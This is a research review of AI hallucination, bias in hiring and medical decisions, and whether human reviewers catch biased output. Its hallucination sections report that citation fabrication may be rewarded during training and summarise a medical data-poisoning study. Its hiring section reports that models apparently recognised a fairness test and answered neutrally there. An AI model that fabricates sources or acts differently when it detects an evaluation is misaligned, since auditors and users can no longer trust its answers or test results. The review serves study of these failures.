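*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how current scoring discourages a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each question twice and gives no answer if the two disagree. Four models each answered 4,326 short factual questions with and without this safeguard. The scores imply the following results.

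| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who compared only accuracy would reject it. If scoring subtracts one point for each error, all four models score higher with the safeguard.

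This shows that common tests favour guessing, but not that they caused models to guess. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for the cause by asking openly available models at several stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in base models and 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but lowered it in the three original base models.

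Post-training did not increase fabrication most where an invented source was most tempting, contrary to what Naboulsi had predicted before collecting the data. A model that has learned to follow instructions may produce citations because the user asked for them. Naboulsi concludes that rewards may cause the fabrication, but that proving this would require changing them during training.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation altogether. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, must always continue the text and cannot detect when it has reached the limit of its data. On this view, rewards could change the style of its answers but not the cause of its errors. They favour an external system that checks each claim against a store of facts and blocks the answer if any claim fails.

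They are right that no reward can teach a model a birthday that is missing from the data. Their stronger claim, that a model can't detect that the fact is missing, fits poorly with the evidence. Zhong and colleagues found that the internal activity of open models, before the models began to answer, reflected how well known a paper was. The two-answer safeguard also reduced errors without any outside source of facts. Models still vary widely in how often they guess, which suggests that training matters.

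### Falsehoods in the training text

A model can answer wrongly because it learned a falsehood from its training data, rather than because it is guessing, and a small amount of false text may be enough. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical errors than models trained on the original text, but did equally well on the public tests that researchers routinely use for medical models.

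False text that makes up only 0.001% of a corpus, or one token in 100,000, can be a large part of what the corpus contains on one subject. Suppose 0.005% of a corpus is about a particular drug, and misinformation replaces a fifth of that text. Only 0.001% of the corpus has changed, but a model that learned the proportions exactly would repeat the false claim about 20% of the time. Its score on a general medical test with a thousand questions, of which perhaps one concerns this drug, would hardly change. An organisation can't treat a good score on a general test as evidence that a model is right about the few topics its staff ask about.

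Alber and colleagues planted their false text deliberately. Accidental errors can have a similar effect, though different writers are less likely to make the same mistake. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives a minimum risk of hallucination for any non-zero rate of false training data, however much data the developers add. As with the pronouns for nurses, a model that always picks the most likely answer follows the majority. It will repeat a wrong dose that appears on 60% of pages, but not one that appears on 20% if the rest agree on the right dose.

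Post-training corrects some widespread falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues give common misconceptions and conspiracy theories as examples. Developers can notice these because they are well known, but a little-known error, such as a wrong drug dose, is harder to find.

The two-answer safeguard is also weak here. If a model has learned a false dose and gives it 90% of the time, both answers will contain that dose 81% of the time. By contrast, if a model spreads its guesses for an unknown birthday evenly over the year, two of them will agree only about once in 365 attempts. Consistent answers are therefore evidence that a model isn't guessing, but not that it's right.

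Alber and colleagues propose comparing answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Their method caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of alarms that were correct, was 85.7%. Together, the two figures imply that about one in five alarms was false. The method depends on what the graph contains, and a rare disease may be missing from both the graph and the training data.

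### Thinly documented places and subjects

Singleton rates can differ greatly between subjects, so a model's error rate depends partly on which subjects its users ask about. In a hypothetical corpus, 95% of the statements about local regulations concern large cities and have a singleton rate of 4%, while the other 5% concern small towns and have a rate of 60%. The overall rate is 6.8%. If half of an organisation's questions are about small towns, a model that always answers should get about 32% of them wrong. The supplier's average error rate could be accurate for questions that resemble the corpus but far too low for this organisation's questions.

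Measured differences between places are smaller than in this example. *Place Matters* (2025) compared answers to legal questions about different places, and Claude's hallucination rate was 45% for one place and 57% for another. Each rate is based on 100 answers, so a gap of that size in a single model could be due to chance. Differences in the complexity of local law could also contribute. The much larger gap between rarely and highly cited papers is better evidence that models make more errors on obscure subjects.

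A fact that is well documented in English may appear once or never in Swahili, so a model answering in Swahili must rely on what it learned from English text. The model can also be worse at understanding questions in Swahili. Training on more Swahili text helps with both problems, while supplying a list of the missing facts helps only with the first.

Training data also lacks facts from after the date it was collected. The singleton rate doesn't account for these gaps, because it predicts only unseen statements from the same source and period as the training data. For example, a model can have ample training data about a tax and still give last year's rate.

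### What retrieval can repair

Many systems now use retrieval, which means they search the web or a collection of documents and add what they find to the user's question. Retrieval suits new and rare facts because one good document can be enough. For example, the model does not need to recall a birthday if a retrieved page gives the date. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) cites research from 2023 which found that retrieval helped most with rarely mentioned facts.

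Letting a model search for documents before it answers does not stop it from guessing. Some facts, such as an unlisted birthday, are in no document, and a search can miss documents that exist. Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful. Naboulsi cites hallucination rates of 17–33% in commercial legal research tools that search a database of cases before they answer.

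Retrieval can also widen the relative gap in error rates between well-covered and thinly covered subjects. Suppose a model without retrieval gets 20% of questions about large cities wrong and 60% of questions about small towns. If searching corrects 80% of the errors about cities but only 40% of those about towns, because fewer pages about towns exist, the error rates fall to 4% and 36%. Answers improve for both, but the error rate for towns is now nine times the rate for cities, up from three times.

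The effect of falsehoods depends on which collection the system searches. If two hundred websites have copied a wrong dose, a web search may return several of them, and the answer will cite sources that agree with each other. A search restricted to an official drug database avoids those pages but reproduces any error or omission in the database. The choice of sources can also introduce a bias that the model didn't have. For example, a hospital that retrieves only from guidelines based on studies of men will get answers that fit men better.

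A model can give a wrong answer even when it has a correct document. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) sets out a theory in which an association that was frequent in pre-training can outweigh the evidence in the user's prompt. If a model has encountered the old dose thousands of times and the retrieved page gives the new one once, it may still answer with the old dose. A link to the right page therefore doesn't guarantee that the answer matches it.

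## How large are the biases found in practical uses?

Some falsehoods in training data concern whole groups of people, and official statistics can sometimes disprove them. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sources such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, along with nine language models. The images, videos and models consistently presented women as younger than men, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women.

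### Younger women and older men

In photographs of celebrities on the film site IMDb, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. These ages are accurate, because they come from dates of birth and dated photographs. But the photographs are an unrepresentative sample, so a model trained on them could wrongly learn that women are generally younger than men.

The researchers compared Google's pictures of people in ordinary jobs with census figures for five broad industries. In sales, women were older than men in every census year examined, but the men were older in the pictures. Text had a similar skew. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, social roles more strongly associated with men also tended to be more strongly associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 roles).

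The pictures affect people too. In an experiment with 459 Americans, participants who had just found a picture of a woman in an occupation guessed an age for its workers that was 1.75 years lower than the control group's guess.

The researchers then asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) to write résumés for 54 occupations. They used 16 female and 16 male names of similar popularity, ethnicity and perceived age, and requested 20 résumés for each combination of name and occupation, 34,560 in total. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. The requests were otherwise the same, so the names caused these differences.

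ChatGPT also scored these résumés from 1 to 100, along with 5,000 others it had written without a given name. Older applicants scored higher, and each year of age added 0.04 points more to a man's score than to a woman's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men had the highest scores, but young women scored above young men.

The scores are weaker evidence of unequal treatment than the ages, because the men's and women's résumés differed in content. A program that gave everyone the same credit for the same experience would still score women lower if their résumés listed less of it. The results also come from a small model in June 2024, and the study does not identify what caused them.

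### Names on job applications

Researchers isolate unequal treatment by changing only the name on an application. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, did this with 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions. They used three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two texts are. For each job, they selected the 10% of résumés most similar to the description and tested whether each racial and gender group had its fair share of those selected.

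White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names had an advantage in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. White men's names had an advantage over Black men's names in every test. These percentages are shares of tests, with one test for each occupation and model. They don't show how large the advantage was or how likely a White applicant was to beat a Black one.

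The result for race also depended on how common the names were. In the main experiment, the White names were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large text corpus as the Black men's names, roughly in line with the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan chose equally frequent names, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in only 22.2%. Much of the original gap may therefore be a penalty for rare names. Such a penalty could still harm real Black applicants, since distinctively Black names are rarer.

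Later tests of chatbots found smaller gaps, often in the opposite direction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted a field experiment on large American employers to test 14 models. Each model received 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs, identical except for a distinctively Black or White name, and answered "yes" or "no" to offering each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, said yes to applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often, compared with a gap of 1.6 points among the human employers. In every 1,000 pairs, the model said yes to only the White applicant about 40 times and only the Black applicant about 18 times, and gave both applicants the same answer in the other 942.

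None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points in the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku. The gaps for five of the models, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
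| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training first reversed the bias and then reduced it. This is plausible, but the evidence for a reversal depends on their only model from before 2024.

A test of newer models found no clear gap in either direction. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants. The racial gap was 0.2 percentage points, and the confidence interval excluded gaps of more than half a point. The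 test was less sensitive for rankings in lending and triage, and could have missed modest gaps there.

The models may also have performed well because they recognised the test. When they ranked four applications that were identical except for the names, they gave a tie every time. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings of applications that also differed in quality, which the models rarely described as tests. In those rankings, being first on the list helped an applicant about as much as any difference in race or gender.

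### Favoured for the job, offered less money

Employers can also use a model to suggest a salary or describe a candidate, and men often still do better in these tasks. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were up to three times more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men. Yet the models recommended lower pay for the women, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar recommended for men.

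Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a smaller salary gap in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for each, acting once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. On a salary of $60,000, that is about $590 to $1,690.

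The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but they differed in descriptive wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. A woman might be described as an "understanding" professional and a man as a "technical" one, because people often describe men and women in such terms. In a smaller experiment with 300 résumés, the researchers varied this wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations they tried, and the male name, title and pronouns raised it in four. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap. Removing names from applications would therefore leave part of the gap.

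Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) found a similar split when they applied ten bias tests to ten leading models in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*. When the models had to choose between two equal candidates, they usually favoured the woman, and they favoured the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions about social class. When they wrote freely, their text still followed gender stereotypes. On BBQ, the test with the janitor and the scientist, they nearly always gave the neutral answer. This supports the earlier suspicion that a good BBQ score is weak evidence about other tasks.

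The preference for women in direct evaluations also appears in Japanese. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models scored Japanese résumés, and the female versions received higher scores on average. The difference was significant in four of the models. It averaged 0.16 points, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. Gaps can be larger in realistic settings. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context to the prompt produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

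### Patients with the same symptoms

The best-known medical case is a commercial program that scored patients to identify those who needed extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the program predicted health spending as a proxy for medical need. The US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to receive the same score. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

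The program did not use race as an input, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score. A swap test would therefore have missed one of the largest biases researchers have found in medical software. The later studies of language models mostly use swap tests, and their results provide little evidence about whether other programs still rely on spending.

Those studies disagree. Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different descriptions of the patient. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients.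 They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. The patterns appeared in all nine models.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found almost no bias. They gave 17 models short cases about patients in pain and varied the patient's race and sex, either stating them or implying them with a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their main study remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On 50 cases written by clinicians, 237 of 238 differences in rated pain were reliably smaller than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The few differences that were significant within a single model favoured Black patients.

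The evidence on opioids was less precise. The researchers' first study, of four models, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a group received a strong opioid. It could therefore have missed a gap as large as the one in a study they cite of real emergency departments, where 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain scores received an opioid.

The choice of model affected the opioid dose far more than the patient's identity did. The share of responses that gave the same White male patients the high dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings. A hospital that checked only for unequal treatment between groups could miss this much larger disagreement between models.

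Omar's team and Young and Matthews asked about different decisions, which may explain much of the conflict between their results. Omar's team also varied housing, income and sexual orientation, and found some of their largest effects for these traits. Another study that Young and Matthews review used patients' actual outcomes to judge triage decisions. It found harmful changes when the case mentioned homelessness, substance use or a psychiatric history, but none for race, language or insurance. Results also vary between models and tasks. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which tested three Chinese models, Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication, while Baichuan was more likely than the other two to leave ethnic minorities out of the teaching cases it wrote.

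Random variation can make a bias look larger than it is. In earlier work on triage, Young and Matthews found that swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. But other researchers found that six clinical models also changed their answers 2.5% to 23.7% of the time when the same prompt was repeated. A model that changes 10% of its answers when the gender is swapped, and 10% when the prompt is repeated, has shown no sign of bias.

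### When is a difference an error?

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether common stereotypes are accurate. According to Guilbeault and colleagues, some argue that stereotypes become common because they capture observable facts about groups, while others argue that they are often exaggerated or imaginary. A model may likewise have learned either a real difference between groups or a distorted record of them.

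The census comparison suggests that the models distort women's ages rather than reflect them accurately, but it covers only one stereotype in one country. Even there, GPT-2 Large's associations between age, gender and occupation helped predict real age patterns in the census. A model can correctly associate some occupations with older workers and still exaggerate how young female workers are.

The medical spending program was also trained on a distorted record. It could predict spending accurately and still be wrong about illness, because the real difference in spending did not reflect a difference in need.

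Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the models had a general preference for White and male names, rather than reproducing real differences in who does which job. Female names had an advantage in some tests for engineers, 15.4% of whom are women, but in none for human resources workers, 76.5% of whom are women.

Salary estimates are harder to classify. American women earn less than men in many occupations, so a lower estimate for a woman may be a good forecast of what she will be paid. If an employer uses that estimate to set her pay, the employer perpetuates the gap. Keita and colleagues had no record of what the candidates earned, so their study shows that models gave different estimates for equally qualified candidates, but not that the estimates were inaccurate.

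A true average can also be irrelevant to an individual. If female applicants for a job had, on average, 1.6 years less experience than male applicants, that would help an employer guess the experience of a woman whose résumé was missing. It would be no reason to mark down a woman whose résumé lists ten years of experience, because the employer already knows how much she has. The hiring tests that change only a name show unequal treatment of this kind, whether or not the stereotype behind it is true.

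In medicine, the correct answer may differ between patients, since sex and ancestry affect the risk of some diseases. A swap test alone therefore cannot show whether a difference is justified. The differences that Omar and colleagues found count as errors because neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported them.

Finally, a name can change an outcome without any group losing on average. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés that differed only in the name. The factual sentences hardly changed, but the sentence assessing the applicant's fit for the job varied more, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, these variations changed decisions in both directions, so an applicant could gain or lose an interview because of a name. Because the changes favoured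 no group consistently, they are random error rather than bias, and a comparison of group averages could miss them.

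## Do people notice and correct biased output?

Many organisations rely on a person to catch biased output before it affects anyone. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review. Official guidance, including the European Union's AI Act, also favours human review. For review to remove a bias, the reviewer normally has to notice it and then decide differently, and researchers have tested both steps.

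### Skewed training pictures

Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, tested whether ordinary users can spot bias in the data used to train an AI system. Across three online experiments, they showed 769 participants a prototype that classified facial expressions, along with pictures from its supposed training data. In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly White and the sad faces mostly Black. A model trained on these pictures could learn to associate skin colour with mood. In the second experiment, all the faces were White.

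Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments in which researchers asked participants whether an AI system treated every racial group equally. In all three, most participants noticed no bias. They usually began to suspect it only when they saw biased results, such as correct answers for White faces and wrong ones for Black faces.

The third experiment had equal numbers of Black and White participants and five sets of training pictures. Two sets linked race with mood, in opposite directions. One had only White faces, one had only Black faces, and one had no link between race and mood. Black participants noticed bias more often than White participants, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

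The researchers' question can't distinguish people who overlooked the pattern from people who saw it but did not realise that a model would learn it. A table of counts might help the first group, and an explanation of how models learn might help the second. *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (Chen and Sundar, 2023) offers some support for using counts, citing work by Anik and Bunt in which information about the demographics of the training data helped users identify biases.

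Judging a system by its results works well for facial expressions, because anyone can see whether a face is smiling. But a recruiter who reads a system's recommendation can't see which applicant would have done the job best.

### Accurate labels can raise trust in a biased system

Chen and Sundar's own experiment used a similar prototype and 430 participants. Some saw a sample of correctly labelled training pictures, and others saw a sample with half the labels wrong. The participants then saw either no results, four correct results, or a biased set in which the system was right about two White faces and wrong about two Black ones.

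Correct labels raised the perceived credibility of the training data by about three points on a seven-point scale, and people who found the data credible trusted the system more. After people saw biased results, credible data no longer increased their belief that the system was competent, but it still made them more willing to act on its output. Their willingness rose by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points, compared with 2.3 to 3.0 points among people who had seen no results.

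Participants who saw the biased results gave an average of 4.07 out of 7 when asked whether the system was racially biased, almost exactly the middle of the scale. Four examples are not much evidence, so some of this caution was reasonable.

Correct labels are also no evidence that a data set is balanced. If every happy face is White and every sad face is Black, all the labels can still be right. A supplier could honestly show users a sample of such data and gain their trust without revealing the imbalance that most of Chen, Jang and Sundar's participants missed.

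### Choosing between equal candidates

Wilson and colleagues tested how biased recommendations affect hiring decisions. They recruited 528 Americans online and analysed 1,526 decisions about 16 occupations, half well paid and half badly paid. For each decision, participants considered two White men, two men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic) and a fifth candidate without the right qualifications. Names and membership of student or cultural associations indicated race. The researchers used the work histories that other participants had rated most similarly in a separate test.

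Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers measured how often the majority was White.

The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias. The neutral version recommended one candidate from each group. The severe version recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The moderate version favoured White candidates about three-quarters of the time, roughly as often as real embedding models had in a simulation of the same task. The researchers also reversed the direction of each bias. All participants made their first decision without AI, then one with each version, in random order.

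The table gives the percentage of recommendations, and the estimated percentage of human decisions, that favoured White candidates.

| Recommendations | AI, well-paid jobs | People, well-paid jobs | AI, badly paid jobs | People, badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3 | – | 41.4 |
| Neutral | 50.0 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 53.7 |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 73.7 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 70.4 |
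| Moderate, for other candidates | 26.3 | 25.0 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
| Severe, for White candidates | 100 | 90.4 | 100 | 84.8 |
| Severe, for other candidates | 0 | 9.3 | 0 | 13.8 |

Without AI or with neutral recommendations, people chose about evenly between groups. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices did not differ significantly from its own. When it was severely biased, they favoured the same group as the AI in 85% to 91% of decisions.

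For well-paid jobs, recommendations severely biased towards White candidates raised the share of decisions with a White majority from 49% to 90%. The 90% figure overstates the AI's influence, because about half the decisions would have gone the same way without it. If nobody moved in the opposite direction, the AI changed the decisions of about 81% of the people who would have chosen otherwise. Human review therefore removed about a fifth of the severe bias in these jobs and none of the moderate bias.

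The design probably made people more willing to follow the advice. With four equally good candidates and three places, even a weak recommendation is a reason to choose one person over another, and following it doesn't mean accepting a worse candidate. Recruiters might resist more if the AI passed over someone clearly better. Each participant also saw severe bias only once, and a single recommendation of two White men is weak evidence that a system is biased.

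The participants had little at stake, because they received a fixed $8.65 and a bad choice had no consequences. They picked the unqualified candidate in 345 of the original 2,300 decisions, so some people were not reading carefully. The researchers excluded those 345 decisions. Wilson and colleagues consider four minutes a realistic limit for a busy recruiter, but people with more time might rely less on the AI.

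### Advice that people rated as poor

After the task, participants rated the quality and importance of the recommendations. Even those who rated the quality as poor were influenced. When severely biased recommendations for well-paid jobs favoured non-White candidates, these participants were 44.6 percentage points less likely to choose a majority of White candidates than they were without AI.

Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, the effect of severe bias depended on its direction. Bias that matched common stereotypes, with White men recommended for well-paid jobs and other men for badly paid ones, changed their choices by only 4 points on average. Bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49 points. The researchers suggest that people recognise a familiar bias more easily. This analysis was exploratory, and because people rated the advice after making their decisions,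 they may have adjusted their opinion of it to fit what they had done.

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, a racial group and high status share a key. Among those who took it first, the share of choices that went against stereotypes was about 13 percentage points higher. Preference for Black candidates in well-paid jobs rose by 13.0 points and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7 points, while preference for Asian candidates in badly paid jobs fell by 12.6 points.

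The University of Washington announced this as a 13% drop in bias, which overstates the evidence. The overall relationship between the order of the tasks and the type of job was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The change was in people's choices overall, so it does not show that the test made them less likely to follow a biased AI.

### Professional reviewers

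A study of professionals found that they relied on AI much less, but were no better protected against its bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory AI system. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased.

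The EU Policy Lab, part of the Commission, reported in an early summary (2024) that the reviewers largely ignored the AI. This is compatible with the 55% figure, because when a decision has two options, ignored advice can still match the outcome about half the time.

The professionals did not reject the discriminatory system's advice more often than the fair system's, which suggests they were not catching bias. A reviewer who ignores all advice blocks some of the AI's bias, but also loses the benefit of a fair system and leaves their own preferences unchecked. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair system reduced gender bias, and concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

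Other studies of professionals and lay people suggest that noticing an AI's bias can help people resist it, but does not always do so. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) cites research by Adam and co-workers in which biased recommendations strongly influenced how both experts and non-experts responded to mental health emergencies. People without the recommendations made unbiased decisions. By contrast, Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which an AI's recommendations favoured German or Turkish candidates, and people relied less on the AI once they noticed its bias.

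### When the AI is gone

Vicente and Matute ran experiments in which people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. The diagnosis depended only on whether dark or light cells were more common, and people could do it almost perfectly without help. A simulated AI correctly diagnosed 50 of 60 pictures but misdiagnosed all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

In the second experiment, people who had the AI's advice misclassified 35% of those ten pictures, compared with 6% for people working alone. After the researchers removed the AI, the group that had used it still misclassified 18% of such pictures, compared with 5% for the other group. For new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, the group that had used the AI classified 58% in the direction of its bias, compared with 43% for the other group.

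In the third experiment, removing the AI lowered the error rate only from 37% to 33%, a difference that could be due to chance. Practising alone first did not protect people either, as their error rate rose from 7% to 37% when they received the AI's advice. Yet 81% of the participants said they had noticed mistakes in the recommendations.

Vicente and Matute (2026) found the effect again in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, which added a control group that never used the AI. Once the AI was removed, people who had used it without first being warned misclassified 24% of pictures of the affected type, compared with 6% in the control group.

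Most people who received no warning said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated the AI's error rate at 19%, close to the true rate of 17%. But while using the AI, this group misclassified 35% of the pictures that it always got wrong. Many of them knew roughly how often the AI failed but did not use that estimate to identify where it failed.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied how people learn a bias from repeated contact with AI. They first asked 50 people to glance at sets of twelve faces and say whether each set was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers answered "sad" 65% of the time.

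New participants then judged each set before they saw the network's answer. They answered "sad" for 50% of sets before any contact with the network, and for 61% in the last round with it. Participants who instead saw other people's answers showed no such change, partly because those answers were less skewed, at 55% sad. Participants also learned less of the network's bias when the researchers told them that its answers came from a person.

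A similar change occurred with a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced images of White men 85% of the time. Participants chose the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces, one of which was always a White man. They chose him 32% of the time before they saw the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead chose him 28% of the time before and 27% afterwards.

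People also misjudged how much an AI had influenced them. In an experiment on estimating the movement of dots, participants thought that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had changed their judgements equally. The accurate algorithm reduced the average error in the estimates people made before seeing its answer from 15.0 to 13.5 points, which suggests that people can learn good judgement from AI as well as bias.

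None of these experiments shows that the effects last. Vicente and Matute removed the AI and tested people in the same session, which took about 13 minutes in the 2026 study. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the learned bias lasted. A case study by Kwong and co-workers, cited by Vicente and Matute, provides some evidence from real work. In it, a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI's predictions.

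### What disclosure and review can achieve

Showing users a sample of training data is unlikely to alert them to a bias, and may raise their trust for the wrong reason. Disclosing the data is more useful to specialists who know which imbalances to look for, especially if it includes counts for each group. Accuracy figures for each group would probably help ordinary users more, since Chen, Jang and Sundar found that people judge bias mainly by a system's results. Suppliers could also provide these figures more easily than a meaningful sample of the billions of pages used to train a language model.

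Human review is better suited to errors that reviewers can check in a single case, such as a recommended nurse without a nursing licence. A moderate bias across many reasonable decisions is much harder to see. Suppose a recruiter reviews 20 shortlists with candidates as evenly matched as those in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, and flags the system as biased if 15 or more favour White candidates. The recruiter would wrongly flag a fair system about 2% of the time, but would flag a system that favours White candidates 74% of the time only about 56% of the time, even with a perfect count.

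If ten such recruiters combined their records, they would have 200 shortlists. Setting the alarm at 115 would keep the risk of a false alarm at 2%, and the alarm would almost never miss the bias. Real candidates differ in quality, so comparing them would require more records and an adjustment for qualifications.

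## How closely does users' confidence match the accuracy of answers?

Vicente and Matute found that people can know roughly how often an AI is wrong and still accept its wrong answers. In experiments with language models, people could barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and access to an AI made them surer of their own answers even when it misled them. Researchers usually test people on questions that the AI often gets wrong, so it is harder to establish how overconfident people are in everyday use.

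### Trust, confidence and behaviour

Studies of how people regard AI answers may measure the trust people report in surveys, their confidence in particular answers, or their behaviour, such as accepting, checking or rejecting an answer. Only confidence in particular answers can be compared directly with accuracy. Behaviour is a rougher guide, because a user who accepts an answer may be 55% or 99% sure of it.

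The largest survey on the subject, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covered 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. This suggests that the practice is common, although the figure depends on people's memory and honesty. It also doesn't show how often they did this, how important the tasks were, or whether the output was wrong, so the survey can't show whether people's confidence is too high.

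### Judging an answer by its explanation

The most direct measurement comes from Steyvers and colleagues, who recruited 301 Americans online. Each participant read 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Participants never saw the model's internal confidence. For the trivia questions, the researchers measured that confidence by asking the model whether its answer was true and recording the probability it gave to "true".

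In the table, lower calibration error and higher AUC are better. The rows on matched wording come from a second experiment, described below.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, users with ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error, users with matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
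| AUC, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, users with ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, users with matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

The models' internal confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75% of the time. Users' confidence was higher for the right answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' explanations did not convey the information in their internal confidence about which answers were doubtful.

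On the multiple-choice questions, most of the users' calibration error was overconfidence. On the trivia questions, their calibration error was only slightly larger than the model's. Self-rated knowledge of the subject made little difference. With GPT-3.5, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, a gap that could be due to chance.

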